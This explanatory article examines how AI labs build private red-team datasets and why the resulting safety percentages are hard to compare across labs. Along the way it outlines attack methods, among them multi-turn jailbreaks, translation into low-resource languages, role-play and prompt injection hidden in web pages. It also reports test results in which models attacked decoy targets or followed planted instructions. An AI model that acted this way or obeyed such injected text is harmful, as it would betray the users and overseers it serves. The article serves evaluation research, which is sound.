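# Private Red-Team Data in AI Labs and the Comparison of Model Risk

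## What red-team data is and how it becomes a safety score

*Red teaming* means trying to make an AI system behave in ways its developer wants to prevent. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this to their own models before releasing them. Testers ask for help with a crime, try to talk a model out of its refusal over a long conversation, or give it a dishonest task inside a simulated computer. The resulting prompts, conversations, simulated tasks, model responses and labels are called *red-team data*. Developers keep much of this data private and publish a summary, often a single percentage.

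Two hypothetical labs each announce that their new model resists 97% of attacks. Lab A sent its model 1,000 blunt requests for forbidden help, one try each, and counted every reply short of a clear refusal as a failure. It found 30 failures, or 3%. Lab B picked 200 harmful goals, gave experienced attackers up to 50 tries at each, and counted a failure only when an expert thought the reply would really help someone do harm. That happened with 6 goals, which is also 3%.

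These results don't show which model is safer. Lab B's model faced better attackers, Lab A applied a stricter rule, and the two labs tested different requests. The number of tries alone could also produce a large gap. If each of Lab A's requests had a 3% chance of working on any one try, independently of the other tries, then 50 tries would succeed on $1 - 0.97^{50}$ of them, or about 78%, and Lab A's score would fall from 97% to 22%. If instead 30 of the requests always worked and the other 970 never did, the score would stay at 97% after 50 tries, and Lab A's published figure is equally consistent with both cases.

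The rule for what counts as a failure can do similar damage. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) held the model responses fixed and changed only the judge, the program that decides whether a response counts as a failure. It ran one automated attack with 520 harmful requests on two older open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and gave the same 1,040 responses to eight judges. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge found more failures in Llama-2 (4.4%, against 1.9% for Llama-3), another found more in Llama-3 (7.7%, against 3.5% for Llama-2), and a human reader found little difference (4.2% for Llama-2, 5.0% for Llama-3). The first gap is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and the human labels come from a single annotator, so this is weak evidence about the two models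 but better evidence about the judges. Of the 34 Llama-3 responses that the second judge flagged and the human did not, 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests for bombs or other weapons.

### From an attack to a percentage

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the term "red team" from military war games to cybersecurity and then to AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes the older usage, in which security experts or members of an organisation plan and carry out attacks on the organisation's systems, sometimes with a "blue team" defending. AI developers use the term more loosely. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines it as methodically probing a system "as an adversary would", but notes that for generative AI it increasingly includes provoking undesired or merely incorrect responses, and that its boundaries remain fuzzy. Lab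 B's exercise would count as red teaming in either sense, but Lab A's is a stretch in the older one, because most adversaries would keep trying after one blunt question.

A *test set* is a fixed selection of red-team data that a lab runs on a model to produce a score. Lab A has one, because it can send the same 1,000 requests to next year's model. Lab B can reuse its list of 200 goals, but its attackers improvised. Replaying their old conversations on a new model would lose the way they adapted to the old model's replies.

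Every test has a *threat model*, a set of assumptions about who the attacker is, what they want, what means they have, and how many tries they get, though labs don't always write it down. The number of tries at one goal is the *attempt budget*, which is one for Lab A and 50 for Lab B. Lab A's test implies a careless or merely curious attacker, while Lab B's implies a skilled and persistent one.

The *success criterion* is the rule that determines which responses count as a failure of the model, and so as a success for the attacker. The *judge* is the person or program that applies it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two because the judge is only a stand-in for the criterion, and often a poor one. For example, if Lab A's judge is a program that searches for refusal phrases, it would mark as safe a reply that opens with an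 apology and then gives the instructions anyway, even if Lab A's criterion is strict enough to count that reply as a failure.

From the verdicts comes the *attack success rate*:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attack goals that the judge counts as achieved}}{\text{attack goals tried}}$$

A model that resists attackers on 97% of goals has an attack success rate of 3%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because in practice researchers count goals, not attacks. If Lab B's attackers used all 50 tries on each of the 194 goals they failed to reach, they made at least 9,700 failed attacks and 6 successful ones. By counting attacks, Lab B could have reported from the same data that its model resists 99.9% of them.

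The score also depends on what the lab attacked. *Safeguards* are protections around a model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, as distinct from the model's own training. OpenAI describes a layered approach that combines refusals trained into the model, classifiers that monitor the whole system, and detection of abuse after the fact. Lab A may have tested a bare model and Lab B a finished product with every filter switched on, and both would still report 97%. OpenAI's own figures for its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, concern refusals. On the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to get forbidden hacking help past the model's refusals), GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures come from the same lab and test set, so a reader can begin to compare them. A rival's figure would come from a different lab and test set, so it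 can't be compared with either in the same way.

Developers publish figures like these in a *system card*, a report of a model's safety test results (some developers call it a model card). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the model's capabilities, safeguards, effects on user wellbeing, honesty and autonomous behavior. Developers can amend system cards after release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and amended it six days later, partly to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. The details in system cards about how developers arrived at their results "can be scant", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

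### What a single record contains

Red-team data comes in several forms, and a percentage means something different for each.

**Policy-violation prompts** are the simplest type. Each record contains one request that the developer's usage policy forbids, the policy area, the model's single reply, and a verdict. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested Claude Opus 4.1 this way and reported harmless responses to 98.76% of violating requests (±0.29 percentage points). It also tested the model on benign requests about sensitive subjects, without which a model that refused everything would look perfect.

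**Human attack conversations** carry far more. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, documented every field of the set they built at Anthropic with paid crowdworkers. Each record has:

- the transcript of the conversation
- the attacker's short description of the plan, and an automated harmlessness score for that description
- the attacker's own rating of success, from 0 to 4
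- an automated score for the most harmful thing the model said
- the size and type of the model
- an anonymous number for the attacker, and the platform that supplied them

A random sample of 1,000 records also has topic tags. A single record contains two measures of success, the human's and the machine's, and they correlate imperfectly.

**Machine-generated attacks** come from a program that rewrites a harmful request, or adds text to it, until the model complies. A usable record keeps the original request with the altered one, because the altered version may be gibberish and the judge needs to know what the attacker wanted. It should also name the model the program used to develop the attack, which may not be the model under test, along with the model's settings and the number of versions tried.

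**Simulated tasks for agents** test models that act through tools, for example by writing and running code. The record contains an instruction, a mock environment with files and accounts, a log of every action, and a check of the outcome. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 has separate tests for malicious coding, malicious use of its programming tool Claude Code, and malicious use of a computer. These tasks are harder to score because an agent that completes eight steps of a fraud and refuses the ninth has, in a sense, refused. In some tasks there is no attacker, and testers give the model a harmless job and check whether it does something nobody asked for.

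**Tests of dangerous capabilities** are more like exams. A record holds a problem in a field such as hacking or biology, the tools allowed, an answer key or automatic check, and a score. The tester wants to know what the model *can* do, so refusals interfere with the measurement, and a high score is the worrying result. Developers use the results to decide how much protection a model needs. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so it gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. If Lab A's model can't write a working exploit and Lab B's can, the same 3% failure rate carries quite different risks, even on identical tests.

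### Finding failures and measuring a rate

A developer may red-team a model to find out what can go wrong or to measure how often it does. The same records can serve either purpose, which is probably why people often confuse the two.

One transcript is enough to discover a failure. If a tester gets a model to plan a poisoning, the developer knows that the failure exists and can start fixing it. Ganguli and colleagues have this use in mind when they define red teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. Even a large dataset can miss whole classes of attack. Theirs holds 38,961 attacks, but informal testing inside Anthropic found a successful class that it lacked, in which the user asks the model to play a malevolent character. They also saw no attempts to obtain malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code.

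A success rate depends heavily on which attacks are in the set. Some of the crowdworkers, who were paid by the task, wrote a template that asked for an insulting term for some group and then just swapped the words. The hundredth variant is worthless to someone looking for unknown failures, but it counts as much in the success rate as the most ingenious attack. The attackers in that project rated roughly 35% of their attempts as successful. That figure describes 324 particular people working on a particular mix of models, and it would have been different if more of those people had used the template, even with the same models.

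Red-team results need to be comparable across labs only when they are used as measurements. If Lab A's testers discover 3 new kinds of failure and Lab B's discover 12, Lab B may have the worse model, or it may have hired better testers and given them another month. Both labs can repair the failures they found without knowing which explanation is right. Chouldechova and colleagues say that much red teaming serves as an "existence proof", with no attempt at quantification, and they don't criticize that use. The problem arises when a lab turns the exercise into a rate and someone compares it with another lab's.

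Findings from a red-teaming exercise can become items in a later test. OpenAI, for example, reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production (actual use of its products) and from human red teaming. Reusing findings this way is efficient, but attacks found by looking for weak spots are not a random sample of the attacks a model will meet. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes questions to guide any red-teaming exercise, including what system is under test, which safeguards it already has, what the threat model is and what counts as success. Readers need the answers to interpret a published rate, though a team looking for unknown failures can manage with rough ones.

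### Published sets and private ones

Public red-team data predates ChatGPT. In 2021 researchers released Bot Adversarial Dialogues, about 5,000 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to get offensive replies from chatbots much smaller than later ones. Another group then used that set as a starting point for having one language model attack another. In August 2022 Anthropic released the much larger collection by Ganguli and colleagues.

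When Ganguli and colleagues released the data, they listed reasons for and against doing so. The data would help others build safety classifiers and study attacks, and few could afford to collect it, since the crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000. But people could also use the transcripts to train harmful models, find weaknesses in deployed systems, or pick out the nastiest passages to cause Anthropic bad press. The team decided to publish largely on their own judgement, and warned that most organisations doing this work have "strong counter-incentives to share their findings".

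There is good evidence that developers rely heavily on private data, mainly from *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024). The paper covers the 50 top entries on a popular ranking of language models in July 2024, which came from 29 separate releases. Developers reported no safety tests for 13 of the releases. Of the 16 with some quantitative result, 11 relied at least partly on undisclosed proprietary data, and 3 of those (Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3) relied on it entirely. Only 3 of the 29 release publications reported results on Anthropic's public set.

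But Röttger and colleagues counted only once, so their figures can't show whether the private share had risen since 2022, and labs may well have kept most of their red-team data private all along. Meanwhile, the supply of open safety datasets was growing fast. The same review found 144 of them, including 17 from 2022, 43 from 2023 and 59 from the part of 2024 it covered. Anthropic was involved in nine of the 144.

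Academic researchers mostly publish and reuse open test sets, while developers use some of those sets but also score their models on collections of their own, which they revise over time. In the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, the most reused set was AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful behaviours that they also used in their own experiment. Between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, Anthropic added policy areas to its single-turn test and replaced some of the prompts. For Claude Sonnet 5, it updated its multi-turn tests to keep up with new forms of attack.

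## How a lab builds an adversarial test set

Revisions like these come late in a process that begins with a policy document. A lab has to decide what its model should resist before it can write attacks to test it. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that OpenAI drew on its usage policies, its moderation service for harmful text, and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Their account dates from the period of GPT-4o and o1, so it describes past practice, but it goes through the early steps one at a time.

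The policy determines what can count as a failure. Outside testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. A list of prompts derived from a policy on forbidden requests would probably have missed this, because the user hadn't requested anything forbidden. Ahmad and colleagues call sorting such findings a key challenge. Staff have to decide whether an existing policy covers each one and, if none does, whether to write a new policy or change what the model is supposed to do.

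Ganguli and colleagues instead left "harmful" undefined, let crowdworkers decide for themselves, and later sorted a sample of the attacks under 20 topic tags. "Other" was a common tag, which suggests that a list of harms drawn up in advance would have missed many. But a lab can't check verdicts against a rule that was never written down, and it needs a written rule if it wants to say its model obeys its policy.

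Labs also change their tests as their policies change. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split self-harm and disordered eating into separate tests, and merged two child-safety tests into one, according to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the system card's appendix. Adding a category can change the overall score even if the model stays the same. If a model gives harmless replies to 99% of requests in each of ten equally large policy areas, and the lab adds an eleventh of the same size where the rate is 88%, the overall score drops to 98%.

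The lab chooses which risks within the policy to test. Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area with a hypothesis: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" OpenAI's staff generally make the first choice because they have seen the early results, and outside experts then widen or sharpen it. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behavior. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they were misinformation and biased pictures of people. If nobody chooses an area, the score includes no failures from it. The score also omits failures in untested languages. Anthropic, for example, ran its single-turn tests of Claude Opus 4.1 only in English, as part of a shortened evaluation.

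### Where the attacks come from

Ganguli and colleagues told their crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and gave them a few example topics. They also asked the workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one subject per conversation. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two replies from the model and picked the more harmful one, which gave the worker two chances per message to get a harmful reply. The researchers assigned models at random and didn't tell the workers which one they were talking to. This was good practice, since a worker who believes a model is weak may try harder.

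About 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced about 80% of the attacks.

Most of the set reflects the habits of about 50 people. When Ganguli and colleagues reran their analysis to account for the most prolific and most skilled workers, the main differences between models remained. But a different 50 people would have produced a different mix of topics. The researchers also didn't know whether their workers knew enough chemistry to tell a working methamphetamine recipe from a bad one.

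OpenAI addressed that last problem by recruiting experts. Scientists, for example, tested the o1 models on designing biological experiments. Ahmad and colleagues gave testers open-ended instructions when they wanted to discover new risks, and set topics and threat models when they wanted structured results. The choice of software also mattered, because testers can explore freely in a chat window, while a form that guides them through specific tasks produces more consistent data but fewer surprises.

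Human attacks are expensive, so labs use models to generate more prompts from the ones testers write. For DALL-E 3, testers found gaps around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the language model that handles prompts before DALL-E 3 refused or adequately rewrote the forbidden ones. The larger set doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of attack, since a thousand variations on twenty prompts may still test only twenty weaknesses. And because GPT-4 helped both write and grade the test, a kind of harm it didn't recognize could be missed at either stage.

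By 2026 OpenAI had automated much of the attacking. It built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by instructing attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. It built another collection, the Production Benchmarks, to represent difficult conversations from actual use of its products. Such conversations are more realistic than invented ones, but they come from OpenAI's customers using its models, and another company's customers may ask for different things.

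Each attack tests a particular version of a model, and Ahmad and colleagues list the trade-offs in choosing one. A version without safety training shows the underlying risk, but it is harder to use and may not show everything the finished model can do. A nearly finished version is closer to what the public will get, but it may lack the monitoring and account bans that come with release. Only the released product has all its protections, but users already have access to it by then. Findings also go out of date when the lab updates the model, which may happen several times during a campaign.

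### Labelling, pruning and freezing

OpenAI asked its testers to write up each finding with the prompt and response, a category, a risk level and notes on how they chose that level. Staff then compared each finding with policy. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, and reviewers in Ganguli and colleagues' project often disagreed about the same transcript. If the lab keeps only its own final verdict, it loses the record of any disagreement and the notes that might explain it.

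The lab then decides whether to remove near-duplicates. Suppose 300 of a set's 1,000 attacks are variants of one template, and the model fails all 300 along with 70 of the other 700. Its failure rate is 37%. If the lab keeps only one copy of the template, the model fails 71 of 701 attacks, or about 10%. The lower figure is a better guide to how many distinct weaknesses the model has. The higher one may be a better guide to what will happen after release, if real attackers copy a template that works. A lab can defend either choice, but readers can't tell from the percentage alone which one it made.

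Cleaning can also remove some of the data on a particular harm. Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attacks that tried to extract personal information, and they filtered possible personal details out of the public release. Some of the addresses they checked seemed to be made up by the model, but they filtered as a precaution because they couldn't easily verify other details, such as social security numbers.

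The lab then freezes the set, which makes results repeatable and tests cheap to run, and lets the lab check that an old weakness hasn't come back. OpenAI tests Astra against jailbreaks from previous testing periods for this reason. But as with Lab B's old conversations, the attacks no longer adapt to the model, which may be a serious drawback. Anthropic had earlier found, using a fixed set of prompts, that instructing a model to be helpful, honest and harmless made it much less toxic. When Ganguli and colleagues had people attack such a model, they found little difference between it and a plain model. They suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than a live conversation.

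One remedy is to use the same attacker for every model and let its attacks vary. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic, in a November 2026 paper, recommended having one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says, and failing the tested model if it slips at any point. OpenAI runs a similar test with attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns. Two models tested this way may receive different prompts, because the attacker changes its approach when a model resists. The comparison is fair if the attacker is equally good at exploiting both models' weaknesses, which is hard to establish.

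### Separate collections inside one lab

A large lab builds several test sets, each with different rules. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has separate groups of tests for catastrophic risks, hacking ability, violations of the usage policy, and safety when the model acts as an agent. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 was broadly comparable to Claude Opus 5 on the standard policy tests. In the agent tests, which Anthropic ran without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model evaluated. Whether Opus 5.5 appears safer than its predecessor therefore depends on which group of tests a reader consults.

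A single subject can appear in two kinds of test. Anthropic covers biological weapons in its multi-turn policy tests, where Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5, and in its catastrophic-risk tests, which measure how much the model could help someone who wanted to build one. A vague answer passes a policy test, but in a catastrophic-risk test it may mean only that the testers haven't drawn out the model's full ability.

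For the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had expert teams use the model on a biological task and graders score their reports, according to thezvi's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic then judged from all the evidence that the model hadn't reached its next threshold for biological risk. thezvi agreed with the verdict but complained that nobody knew what number would have changed it. The procedure produced no attack success rate to compare with the policy tests.

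Two tests may also use different versions of a model. To measure how well Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic tested a variant with reduced safety training. Its policy tests on influence operations, where it found that Opus 5.5 had got worse, measure the behavior of the model that people use.

OpenAI divides its tests along similar lines. On the Production Benchmarks, a response fails if OpenAI's safety policies disallow it. Tests for users under 18 apply stricter rules on subjects such as eating disorders and romantic roleplay, so a reply that is acceptable for an adult can fail when the user is a teenager. In the multi-turn jailbreak tests, a response fails if it could meaningfully help someone do harm. Most of the alignment tests have no hostile user, and the model fails if it gets around a restriction or misleads the person it works for.

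ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking challenges, appears under different headings in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards. Anthropic uses it to measure the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI used the hardest problems to test for misbehavior, planting a decoy target outside the assigned one and counting an attack on the decoy as a failure. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

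There is less evidence on Google. Kumari reports that Google DeepMind combines automated tests with manual red teaming by specialist teams, and that its Gemini documentation covers content safety and advanced capabilities separately. This fits the pattern at the other two companies. But system cards describe tests rather than departments, so the claim that separate teams also hold the underlying data is an inference.

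### The selection effect

Labs tend to keep the attacks that worked, since they learn very little from an attack that every model resists. This produces a *selection effect*, a distortion caused by keeping test items because a particular model failed them.

Suppose models A and B each fail 10% of the same 1,000 attacks, so they are equally safe by this measure. Suppose also that their failures are independent, so an attack that works on A is no more likely than any other to work on B. A's developer keeps only the 100 attacks that A failed. When both models are tested on those attacks again, A fails all 100 and B fails about 10. The developer then trains A on the 100 attacks until it fails only 2.

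| Attacks | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| The original 1,000, before training | 10% | 10% |
| The 100 that A failed, before training | 100% | about 10% |
| The same 100, after training A on them | 2% | about 10% |
| 1,000 new attacks from the same source, after training | unknown | about 10% |

A first looks ten times as dangerous as B and then five times as safe, and neither ratio describes how the two models compare on the original attacks. Retesting A on all 1,000 attacks after training doesn't help much. If A still resists the 900 it resisted before, it will fail 2 of 1,000, or 0.2%, but only because it was trained on the 100 it used to fail. On new attacks, A might fail almost none if it learned a general lesson, or it might still fail 10% if it only learned to recognize those 100.

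If B's developer does the same with the 100 attacks that B failed, each lab will find before training that its rival's model is much safer than its own. After training, each will find the opposite, even though both labs are reporting honest results from carefully kept data.

In practice, a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some of A's 100 failures may have been due to chance. Suppose 50 attacks always work on A, and the other 950 each work about one time in 19, which adds about 50 failures on a typical run. When the developer replays the 100 attacks it kept, A fails the 50 reliable ones and about 3 of the rest. Its failure rate drops from 100% to about 53% without any training, so chance would account for part of any improvement measured after training. The failures of two models are also unlikely to be independent, especially if one model is the successor of the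 other. If 60 of the 100 attacks also worked on B, B would fail 60% on replay. The distortion would be smaller, but B would still look safer than A when it isn't.

A test set built from several models' failures is biased against all of those models. If the developer keeps every attack that worked on A or B, it has about 190, and each of the two models fails 100 of them, or 53%. The set compares A and B fairly, but a third model, C, that also fails 10% of all attacks, independently of A and B, will fail only about 19 of the 190 and so look about five times as safe as either.

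GPT-6 Astra is in roughly C's position on OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set. The attacker models made those prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected. The cyber scores quoted earlier, 91.5% for Astra and 59% for Sol, appear to come from this set. Some of the gap is probably real, since Astra also did better against the adaptive attackers, which OpenAI had kept out of its training. The two percentages don't show how much of the gap comes from the choice of prompts.

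Chouldechova and colleagues call an attack *direct* if the attacker develops the prompt on the same system it will be tested on, and *transfer* if the attacker develops it on a different one. They also treat the prompts in a test as a sample from a wider population of attack goals. In the example, the 100 attacks are direct for A and transfers for B, and the population they represent is attacks that beat A, which is unsuitable for comparing A with B.

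### Training on the test

Labs have good reason to train on red-team data. A developer that found a way to extract weapons advice and didn't fix the model would be open to much worse criticism than one that published bad statistics. But once the model has been trained on an attack, the developer can no longer use that attack to measure how the model will handle ones it hasn't seen, which is what readers of a safety score usually want to know.

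Reuse can affect the scoring of replies as well as the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues directed nearly half of their attacks at one large model and used the workers' choices between its replies to train a program that scores harmlessness. They then trained other models to get high scores from this program and used it again to measure how harmful those models were under new attacks. By its scores, the larger trained models were harder to attack, but the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The program may have detected a real difference that the attackers missed, or the larger models may have been better at getting high scores without being less harmful. The attacks were already new, so holding back attacks alone would not have shown which explanation was right.

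A lab can largely solve this problem by keeping some items out of training. Suppose A's developer trains on 50 of the 100 attacks that A failed, chosen at random, and holds back the other 50. After training, A fails 2% of the first group and 40% of the second. Training has therefore fixed 60% of the similar attacks that were held back, which is real progress but much less than one would infer from the 2%. If the developer also recorded that the 100 came from a set of 1,000, it can estimate that A now fails about 4% of attacks from that source (40% of 10%), assuming that A still resists the attacks it resisted before. That figure can fairly be compared with B's 10%. The estimate depends on a record of the 900 unsuccessful attacks, which a team looking only for failures has little reason to keep.

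Holding back random items works badly when many of them are similar. If 40 of 100 attacks are variants of one template, a random half-split will put about 20 on each side, and a model that learns to spot the template will pass the held-back copies too. Holding back a whole source of attacks is safer. OpenAI did this for its fixed jailbreak set, where half the prompts come from an attacker model that OpenAI didn't use to generate training data. A single score for both halves doesn't show whether the model handles them equally well, since 90% overall could mean 90% on each half, or 100% on the familiar attacker's prompts and 80% on the new one's.

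OpenAI also built several of Astra's alignment tests after training had finished, which rules out direct training on them but not selection. For one test, OpenAI placed a simulated message board containing improper instructions where the model would encounter it, and repeatedly revised the set-up to draw out bad behavior. Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time and Astra never did. If OpenAI made those revisions while testing Sol, the test put Sol at a disadvantage, even though neither model had trained on it.

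### When scores approach 100%

A test set becomes less useful as models improve. If one model fails 2 of 1,000 attacks and another fails 5, they score 99.8% and 99.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Labs then retire the set or make it harder. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks because its older Standard tests had become "relatively saturated". For the same reason, it dropped two tests for Astra of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic added harder tests of safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6.

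The replacements may not stay useful for long. OpenAI introduced its current automated prompt-injection tests with GPT-5.6, and Astra already resists 99.79% of attacks in one of them and 99.99% in another. Astra is still vulnerable to other attacks. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, an outside company that builds red-teaming tools, attackers with 15 tries per scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. At the 0.21% failure rate from OpenAI's test, at least one of 15 independent tries would succeed about 3% of the time. The two tests differ in other ways, but Gray Swan's attacks are probably harder for Astra to resist than OpenAI's.

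Labs usually build a harder test set from attacks that have already worked. OpenAI designed the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The same model can therefore score 99% on the old set and 80% on the new one without becoming less safe. Its successor will then be tested on cases chosen because earlier models failed them, and some of its improvement will come from that selection.

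A lab can connect scores from an old test set to scores from a new one by running several models on both before it retires the old set. OpenAI does part of this by rerunning earlier models on its current tests and reporting their results beside Astra's. It advises against comparing those results with scores in previous system cards, because the policies, graders and datasets have changed. The reruns may also use later versions of the earlier models, so Sol's score in the Astra card may come from a slightly different version of Sol than the one OpenAI first released.

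## Why the threat models are narrow

A harder test set still covers only some attackers and some harms. Chouldechova and colleagues offer a precise way to describe which ones. They define a threat model as a combination of three parts:

$$\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$$

The success criterion, $s$, assigns 1 to a response that counts as a failure of the model and 0 to any other. The goal distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, describes what attackers want and how often they want each thing. The conditions, $\mathcal{C}$, include the attacker's knowledge, resources and limits. The judge approximates the criterion, and a list of prompts approximates the distribution. The attack success rate estimates how often attacks succeed under one combination of criterion, distribution and conditions, so changing any of the three changes what the rate estimates.

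A precise threat model can still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting any response that contains the word "hibiscus" as a failure.

Two common kinds of test show how different these combinations can be. In one, a tester asks a chatbot harmful questions in English. In the other, an attacker hides instructions in a web page that an AI agent reads for a user.

| | Harmful questions in English | Hostile text in a web page |
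|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | The reply gives real help with a forbidden request | The agent does what the hidden text tells it to do |
| Attack goals | Weapons advice, fraud and other things the usage policy forbids | Stealing the user's data, deleting files, moving money |
| Conditions | The attacker is the user, sends one message, and the model has no tools | The attacker controls the page but not the conversation, and the agent can use the user's accounts |

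A model that refuses every harmful question can still fail the web-page test, because the user in that test asks for something harmless and the model has no reason to refuse. Another model might ignore all instructions in web pages but explain how to make a bomb to anyone who asks.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) reports results for both kinds of attack, although its harmful requests are coding tasks rather than questions. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%. When attackers hid instructions in outside content and had 15 attempts, they succeeded 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. The gap in refusals is about 2 of the 61 requests, so it could easily be noise. But the refusal rates alone gave no reason to expect that attackers would succeed about seven times as often against Haiku 5.5 on the other test.

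### What the test sets leave out

OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts covers three kinds of harm: biology, violence and cybersecurity. A model could refuse every prompt in the set and still help with fraud, which OpenAI tests separately in agents. Anthropic's 112 harmful computer tasks also fall into three areas: surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content, and abuse at scale.

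The choice of harms can greatly change the result. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), which tested models on risks to teenagers, reports negative scores for 51% of responses about offline personal safety but only 19% of responses about law and public order. GLM-4-32B, which came first in the study's multi-turn test, got negative scores on 12 of 15 items about the commercialization of minors, attempts to move them to private channels, and labor rights. A lab without such items would miss these failures. When a lab keeps its prompts private, readers may learn that it has a "child safety" category without learning whether the category covers any of these risks.

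The best evidence on language coverage concerns public data. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets for their coverage of Hausa, Swahili and French. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. They warn that a dataset with 20,000 examples in 14 languages may have only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of them, checked by one person. In one project that used the same steps for Hausa and Swahili, the Swahili text met the project's threshold for translation quality but the Hausa text did not.

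Onuoha and colleagues connect these gaps to a 2026 experiment by Marx and Dunaiski on commercial models. Translating a harmful request into a language with little training data had once worked well as an attack but had mostly stopped working. Multi-turn attacks in the same languages still produced harmful responses 42% to 71% of the time. Developers seem to have fixed the weakness that was easier to test. The audit didn't count unreleased data, so the labs' private datasets may be better, but nobody outside the labs can check.

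The number of turns matters in English too. According to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), most safety evaluations still test only a single turn, including HarmBench, a popular public test. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten models as AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, in conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. For eight of the ten, the unsafe rate rose with each increase in length. Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, only 16% did so on the first turn. Another 16% first became unsafe on the sixth or seventh turn, which a five-turn test would have missed.

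Labs run multi-turn tests with simulated users. Anthropic's election tests include these conversations and 600 single requests, half of them harmful. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests and behaved appropriately throughout 99% of the longer conversations. This is good evidence about elections and simulated users who follow Anthropic's instructions, but it may not apply to other subjects or to people who try their own ideas.

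An agent's tools affect how easily hidden instructions can mislead it. The 7.1% figure for Haiku 5.5 combines 0.2% for coding, 4.0% for tool use and 24.4% for operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic's chart of this benchmark includes other developers' models, but three of those models (Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3) have no results for screen-based tasks, where Haiku 5.5 did worst. An overall average for these three could therefore make them look better than they are.

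The attacker's skill and patience also matter. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models, and Anthropic reports running it 200 times on each of 54 coding and computer-use scenarios. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts worked on Haiku 5.5. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 1.5% of the time, far below the 24.4% on the benchmark's screen-based tasks. The two tests use different scenarios, but an attacker that learned the weaknesses of old models may also be weak against a new one. OpenAI's adaptive attackers come from its own internal exercises, so outsiders can't easily judge how they compare with a skilled person who spends a month on one target.

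Most products also give the model a *system prompt*, standing instructions that come before the user's first message. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than without a system prompt. In the election conversations, however, the older Haiku 4.5 behaved appropriately 93% of the time without the system prompt and 87% of the time with it, although some of that gap may be due to chance.

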